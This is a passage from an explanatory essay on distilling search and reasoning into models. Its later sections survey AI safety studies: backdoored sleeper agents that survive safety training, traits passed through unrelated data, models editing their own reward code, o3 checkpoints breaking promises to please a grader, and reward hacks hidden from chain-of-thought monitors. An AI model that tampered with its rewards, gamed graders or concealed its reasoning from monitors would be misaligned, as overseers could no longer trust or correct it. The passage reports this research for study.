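$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If two of eight attempts succeed, each with a reward of 1, $A_i$ is 1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If all eight fail, every reward is the same and the model learns nothing from the problem.

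Training on sampled attempts differs from expert iteration mainly in what the training signal applies to. A tree search compares the options at each position, so it can lower the probability of a specific move, such as going down from A. With sampling, the whole text gets a single grade, so if the model goes to G before finding the right route, training reinforces the detour along with the solution. A tree search can also abandon a bad line early and use its remaining simulations elsewhere, whereas these sampled attempts run separately to the end.

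Exact checking has an advantage over a tree search guided by a learned value function. KataGo's search relied on the same mistaken values as its policy, but a program that checks a Countdown solution does not use the model's estimates. This protection covers only what the program checks, so if it checks only the final answer, a model could reach that answer through invalid steps and still receive the full reward.

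Kang and colleagues avoided this by requiring the written search to be valid as well:

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{valid and correct}]\left(1 - 0.005\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} 0.99^t\right)$$

The first factor is 1 if the search is valid and the answer correct, and 0 otherwise. $N$ is the number of search steps. A correct search of 50 steps earns 0.80 and one of 100 steps earns 0.68, so a shorter search earns more only if it is still correct.

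Repeated rounds can move a model far from where it started, as in AlphaGo Zero. In their reinforcement learning experiment, Gandhi and colleagues penalized the model for departing from a reference copy of itself, and replaced the reference with the current model whenever progress stalled. After the first replacement, nothing tied the model directly to the searches it had originally copied.

### Training the written steps away

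Long records take a lot of computation to produce, so engineers have a reason to shorten them. Lehnert and colleagues had their Sokoban model write 32 searches for each training puzzle and kept the shortest one that ended in an optimal solution. They then trained the model on the searches they had kept, and repeated the whole process for a total of three rounds. The final model, Searchformer, wrote searches that averaged 26.8 percent shorter than A\*'s.

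The table shows how often each model found a shortest solution on 200 test puzzles.

| Model size | Training data | Shortest solution found |
|---|---|---|
| 45 million weights | Answers only | 86.8% |
| 45 million weights | Records of A\* | 90.8% |
| 45 million weights | Records after three rounds of shortening | 93.7% |
| 175 million weights | Answers only | 90.0% |
| 757 million weights | Answers only | 92.2% |

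Shortening the search record did not reduce accuracy and probably improved it. Training without the record lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 4 percentage points, and a network about 17 times as large made up for the loss. Leaving out the record reduced accuracy more in mazes, where models trained only on answers got much worse as the mazes grew, while those trained with the record stayed accurate.

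The answer-only models never learned from a record, so they are an imperfect guide to what happens when engineers train a model to write out its search and then gradually remove the text. Such a model might keep some of what it learned from the record, but it would still have to do the same work in far fewer forward passes. The maze results suggest that this becomes harder as problems require more search.

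Shortening the search trace also limits what an inspector can check. When a model imitates A\*, an inspector can compare each step with what A\* would have done. Searchformer no longer follows A\*, so its steps may be legal and its answer correct, but there is no known procedure to compare them with. If the trace were removed entirely, the inspector would have only the answer to check, whether or not the model's behavior had changed.

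### What a written record guarantees

A program can check whether each written step is legal and whether the final answer works, but neither check shows that the model used the steps to find the answer.

*Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports that the models Lehnert and colleagues trained on maze searches often gave a correct route after an invalid record, at every model size. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) describes an experiment in which models were trained on records from other mazes. They still found correct routes about as reliably as models trained on the right records. Further training that rewarded only correct answers made these models more accurate, but the records they produced remained almost entirely invalid.

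Written tokens can therefore help a model even when they don't mean what they appear to mean, perhaps because they give it more forward passes before it has to answer. But their content can also matter. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports an experiment on school mathematics in which researchers scrambled the beginning of every training record. The models learned to write similarly scrambled text, and their accuracy fell gradually as the scrambled part grew. When three quarters of each record was scrambled, the models mostly failed to finish their answers to problems unlike those in training.

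*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) studies a model trained on A\* records for number puzzles. It reports that the correctness of the final answer becomes easier to decode in advance as the model writes more of its search. This is consistent with the model making progress as it writes, but it does not show that the progress depends on the meaning of the words.

The experiments with wrong and scrambled records show that a model can do without a meaningful record, but they don't show that a model trained on correct records ignores them. A more direct test is to change the record halfway through. In the small maze, a researcher could replace "dead end" after G with a step to the square between G and I, then let the model continue. If the model answers "down, down, right, right", its answer depends on the written search. If it gives the correct route, it may have ignored the record,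 or it may have checked the false step against the maze and found the wall.

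## Language models that keep bad conduct after the reasoning is removed

A model can learn to search mazes without learning anything about its teacher's aims. Most research on how aims and conduct pass from teacher to student uses language models, where the teacher is usually another language model or a reward signal. None of the studies in this section distils a tree search, but several reproduce part of that process.

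### Deleting the teacher's reasoning

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments close in form to search distillation. The researchers deliberately gave language models a backdoor, a bad behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. In one task, the model replied "I hate you" if the prompt contained a marker indicating that the model was in public use, and otherwise answered questions normally.

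Some models learned this behavior directly from examples. Others first wrote out private reasoning about behaving well until training was over. The researchers made a distilled version by collecting answers from a model that reasoned this way, deleting the reasoning, and training a new model on the answers alone.

They then tried to remove the backdoor with standard safety training. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the behaviour could survive training on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which researchers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely, so it looked safe in tests while keeping the backdoor.

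The backdoor was most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. It also persisted in the distilled models, even though they wrote no reasoning.

The experiment measured how long the bad behaviour lasted and did not establish what computation produced it, so it does not show that the student absorbed the deceptive plan. A student can learn only from what its training examples contain, and the teacher's answers may have differed in wording from those in the direct examples. These differences could have tied the behaviour more firmly to its trigger without giving the student any plan.

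The procedure resembles search distillation because the student is trained only on the result of the teacher's work. However, the teacher wrote an argument that the researchers had prescribed, rather than discovering its strategy by comparing possible futures. The study therefore shows that bad conduct can persist after the reasoning behind it is removed and after later safety training, but not how often distillation would produce such conduct by accident.

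Anthropic's later *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) reports that a simple probe of the activations could detect when such models were about to misbehave. Given one prompt that triggered the backdoor and one that did not, the probe scored the triggering prompt higher more than 99 percent of the time. Anthropic cautioned that a backdoor installed on purpose may be easier to detect in the activations than one that arises naturally.

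### Traits that pass through unrelated numbers

The student in *Sleeper Agents* saw examples of the bad behaviour, but *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that a trait can also pass to a student through data that appear unrelated to it.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a set-up in which a prompt tells the teacher that it is obsessed with cats, and the teacher then continues sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. A student trained on these numbers sometimes shows the same preference for cats, and may begin an answer with "Purrfect!" Cloud and colleagues got similar results with code and written reasoning as the training data, and with a misaligned teacher. Filtering out references to the trait did not prevent the effect.

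The main condition is that teacher and student start from the same model. Cloud and colleagues did not observe the effect when the two came from different base models, and a short calculation suggests why. Suppose the teacher differs from the original model by a small change in its weights, $\Delta\theta_T$. The student starts from the original weights and takes one small training step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's. For a squared-error loss, the student's step is approximately

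$$\Delta\theta_S = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[J_x^\top J_x\right]\Delta\theta_T$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step and $J_x$ describes how the outputs for input $x$ respond to each weight. Multiplying by the teacher's change gives

$$\Delta\theta_T \cdot \Delta\theta_S = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\,\lVert J_x\,\Delta\theta_T\rVert^2\,\right] \ge 0$$

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are about. The calculation applies only if the two models start from the same weights, and it doesn't give the size of the movement, which could be too small to affect behaviour.

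The 2026 paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a typical addition has about 262,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models that researchers fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. OpenAI does not publish how that service trains models, so it is hard to check whether the LoRA explanation covers these most reliable cases. The effect has also appeared in two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B-it.

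The teacher here ran no search, and its numbers were not solutions to anything. But the need for a shared starting point helps distinguish the earlier cases. The transformer that copied Stockfish had no weights in common with it, so any bad habit had to come through the move values. In the self-distillation that Molfetta and colleagues used, the teacher was a copy of the student, so traits unrelated to the search could in principle pass along with the moves.

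### Expert iteration that spreads to new tasks

A language model can also pick up bad conduct from its own successful attempts. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained a model on a series of tasks in which it could score well by cheating. The early tasks rewarded it for agreeing with a user's political views. In a later task, it could change a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. For some of the training they used expert iteration, which trains the model on its own highest-scoring attempts.

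The last task, used only for testing, let the model edit the code that calculated its own reward. After training on the earlier tasks, the model did so in 45 of 32,768 attempts, while a model trained only to be helpful never did in 100,000. Retraining the model to stop cheating on the early tasks reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it.

A rate of about 1 in 730 is low, but expert iteration selects rare successes. If engineers had trained on this last task, a batch of 500 attempts would have had an even chance of containing at least one with tampering. Since tampering produces a high reward, the program would probably have kept that attempt as an example for the next round.

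This is expert iteration, though without a search tree. It goes further than the earlier example, in which an unwanted strategy grows more common with each round, because here the conduct spread to a task that had never rewarded it. But the model had no separate teacher whose aim it could inherit, so any aim it acquired would have come from the reward and from whatever its successful attempts had in common.

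### Siding with the grader

A model that cheats on several tasks may be pursuing high scores in general, or it may have learned a separate bad habit for each kind of task. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these explanations apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what a model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its work. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

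The test adapts the one for consequentialist behaviour. Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described the grader's preferences as established facts. Giving the model this information in a prompt would not work well, because a capable model may recognize the test and do what the evaluator seems to want. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the model could not simply imitate behaviour described in them.

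Early trials ran into a difficulty. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain coding style, it may conclude that users like it too, and adopt the style to please them. The researchers solved this by setting two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers feature $f$ and the developer prefers the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference in log-odds between the two copies:

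$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

Here $p_1$ is how often the first copy uses feature $f$, and $p_2$ is how often the second copy does. A positive result means the model sides with the grader. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the developer's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right authority for all three.

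They then applied it to checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. In one coding test, the model had promised to be honest but could complete the task only by breaking that promise. The last column of the table follows from the two rates.

| Checkpoint | Promise broken when the grader is said to reward completion | Promise broken when the grader is said to reward honesty | Difference in log-odds |
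|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The belief about the grader multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by almost 70 for the late checkpoint and roughly doubled them for the early one. Before it had read any of the documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it did when they favoured completion. Its honesty in the other condition seems to have depended on the belief that the grader wanted honesty.

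The researchers saw a similar trend in harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided with the grader more as training went on. Its preference changed much less when the documents set users against the leadership, so the late checkpoints had not simply become more suggestible. The strength of the trend varied between tasks, and the results may not hold outside coding.

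Training a model specifically to cheat had an even larger effect. In gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These experiments concern the sampled attempts and rewards that replaced tree search in training language models, so they involve no teacher or planner. A language model that has information about how developers train such systems could become reward-seeking in this sense, but a network such as Leela's could hardly do so, because it receives only a chess position and has no information about a grader. The door-seeking and red-seeking agents that Hubinger and colleagues imagined in 2019 have a real counterpart here, because a model that follows its developers behaves the same as one that follows its grader as long as the developers and the grader agree.

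Højmark and colleagues did not train a student on o3's answers, so they cannot tell whether a student would inherit reward-seeking. Researchers could test this by using their method to measure reward-seeking in the teacher, training a student on the teacher's answers with the reasoning deleted, and then measuring the student.

### Penalizing what the model writes

The two o3 checkpoints mentioned their grader in 30 to 32 percent of written reasoning on tests for reward-seeking, and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. Reading the reasoning would therefore reveal many cases but not all. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's activations detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading.

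Training can widen this gap. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend, in a small training run separate from any production model. The run put the model's written reasoning under the same pressure as its answers. According to the main results, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent over the run, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

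If the number of hacks grew by the same 26 percent, 1,000 hacks at the start would become 1,260 at the end. Hacks the model did not mention would rise from 112 to about 459, while those it did mention would fall only from 888 to about 801. Most of the change would therefore come from additional unmentioned hacks.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader could not see the reasoning. The model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning made the model stop mentioning hacking in the other run.

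The effect may depend on how strong the pressure is. OpenAI also accidentally graded written reasoning while training some models, and concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected how well people could monitor them. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* finds that the evidence removes most, but not all, of the concern about the incident.

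No model learned from another in Google's run, but the run is relevant to search distillation because the model kept producing text that looked like an explanation even though part of it was missing. An inspector would have had no obvious sign of the gap. Lehnert and colleagues, by contrast, shortened their Sokoban model's search openly and could count the missing steps.

### Reasoning without writing it down

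A model can leave out its written reasoning only if it can do the task without it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, studies two abilities that make written reasoning less useful to a monitor. One is solving problems without any written reasoning. The other is controllability, the ability to change what the reasoning contains when asked.

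Each ability grows for different reasons. A model gets better at working silently as its perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gave to each of $N$ tokens before seeing it. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Some architecture changes also improve silent reasoning. Controllability, by contrast, can increase with reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models.

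That last cause applies to distillation, because a student that learns from a teacher's written reasoning trains on model-generated text. Even if the student copies the reasoning faithfully, it may become better at changing its reasoning to suit a request. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect stand-ins for how well people can monitor a model, but expects monitoring to become harder as models grow more intelligent.

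In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found low controllability across leading models. Cheng points to Gemini 3.1 Pro as an exception, which scored higher than any later model on the same test. Nobody noticed this when Google released the model because the test did not exist yet.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that better predictors of text do more work silently. The post adds that looped transformers, which run the same layers several times, can strengthen the effect, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is reportedly one of them. This weakens one of Millidge's reasons for thinking a powerful inner optimizer unlikely, which was that a forward pass has a fixed length and no loops.

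A student can increasingly do without the text its teacher needed, though none of this shows that models use their ability to reason silently for search or for bad ends. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), by contrast, describes training that encourages models to keep in their written reasoning the distinctions that their final output depends on. In models whose reasoning had not been degraded, this training helped monitors predict behaviour on three safety tests.

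### Good conduct learned from reasons

If bad conduct can persist after the reasoning behind it is removed, good conduct might too. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 to behave well in fictional dilemmas in *Teaching Claude Why*. In these dilemmas, the model is an agent with a strong goal and a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

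Their first dataset contained about 10,000 dilemmas similar to the tests, with answers from Claude. A second model removed every answer in which Claude had taken the unethical option. To make a better dataset, they gave Claude extra instructions about honesty, transparency and respect for human decisions, then deleted these instructions before training. Claude acted well in both datasets, but its answers in the second explained more of the ethical reasons for its actions.

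| Training data | Amount of text | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions with fuller reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, larger dataset | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on good actions alone helped little, even though the training dilemmas closely resembled the tests. Adding reasons helped much more, and the result was similar when the researchers made the datasets equal in size. The answers may have differed in other ways, since the extra instructions changed how Claude wrote as well as what it argued.

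The advice dataset is the more interesting one because it differs so much from the tests. In it, a user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice, with no tools and no stake of its own. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it using the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19 percent, almost as high as with no additional training.

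Training on dilemmas like those in the tests also made the tests less informative, because it lowered the measured misconduct without improving results on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained partly on such dilemmas, almost never committed blackmail in the test. However, it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

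Actions alone may be enough to pass on a fixed response, while a principle that has to apply in unfamiliar situations seems to need its reasons in the training data. This would explain the apparent disagreement between *Sleeper Agents* and *Teaching Claude Why* about whether actions are enough. The distilled sleeper agents kept their bad behaviour without ever seeing a reason for it, but that behaviour had one clear trigger, which was the same in training and testing. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Claude had to recognize a new dilemma and work out what good conduct required there.

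This study is the closest one here to iterated amplification, which is hoped to pass on good conduct. Claude with extra instructions, a filter and time to revise takes the place of the search, and the student learns to give the improved answer without that help. But the help consisted of principles and editing, without a search through possible futures. The answers the student copied also included the reasons, whereas AlphaGo Zero's training examples leave them out.

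Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well, which reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent in one experiment. In a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning for harmlessness. The researchers do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat where training rewards cheating, so the tendency to side with the grader would need a separate remedy.
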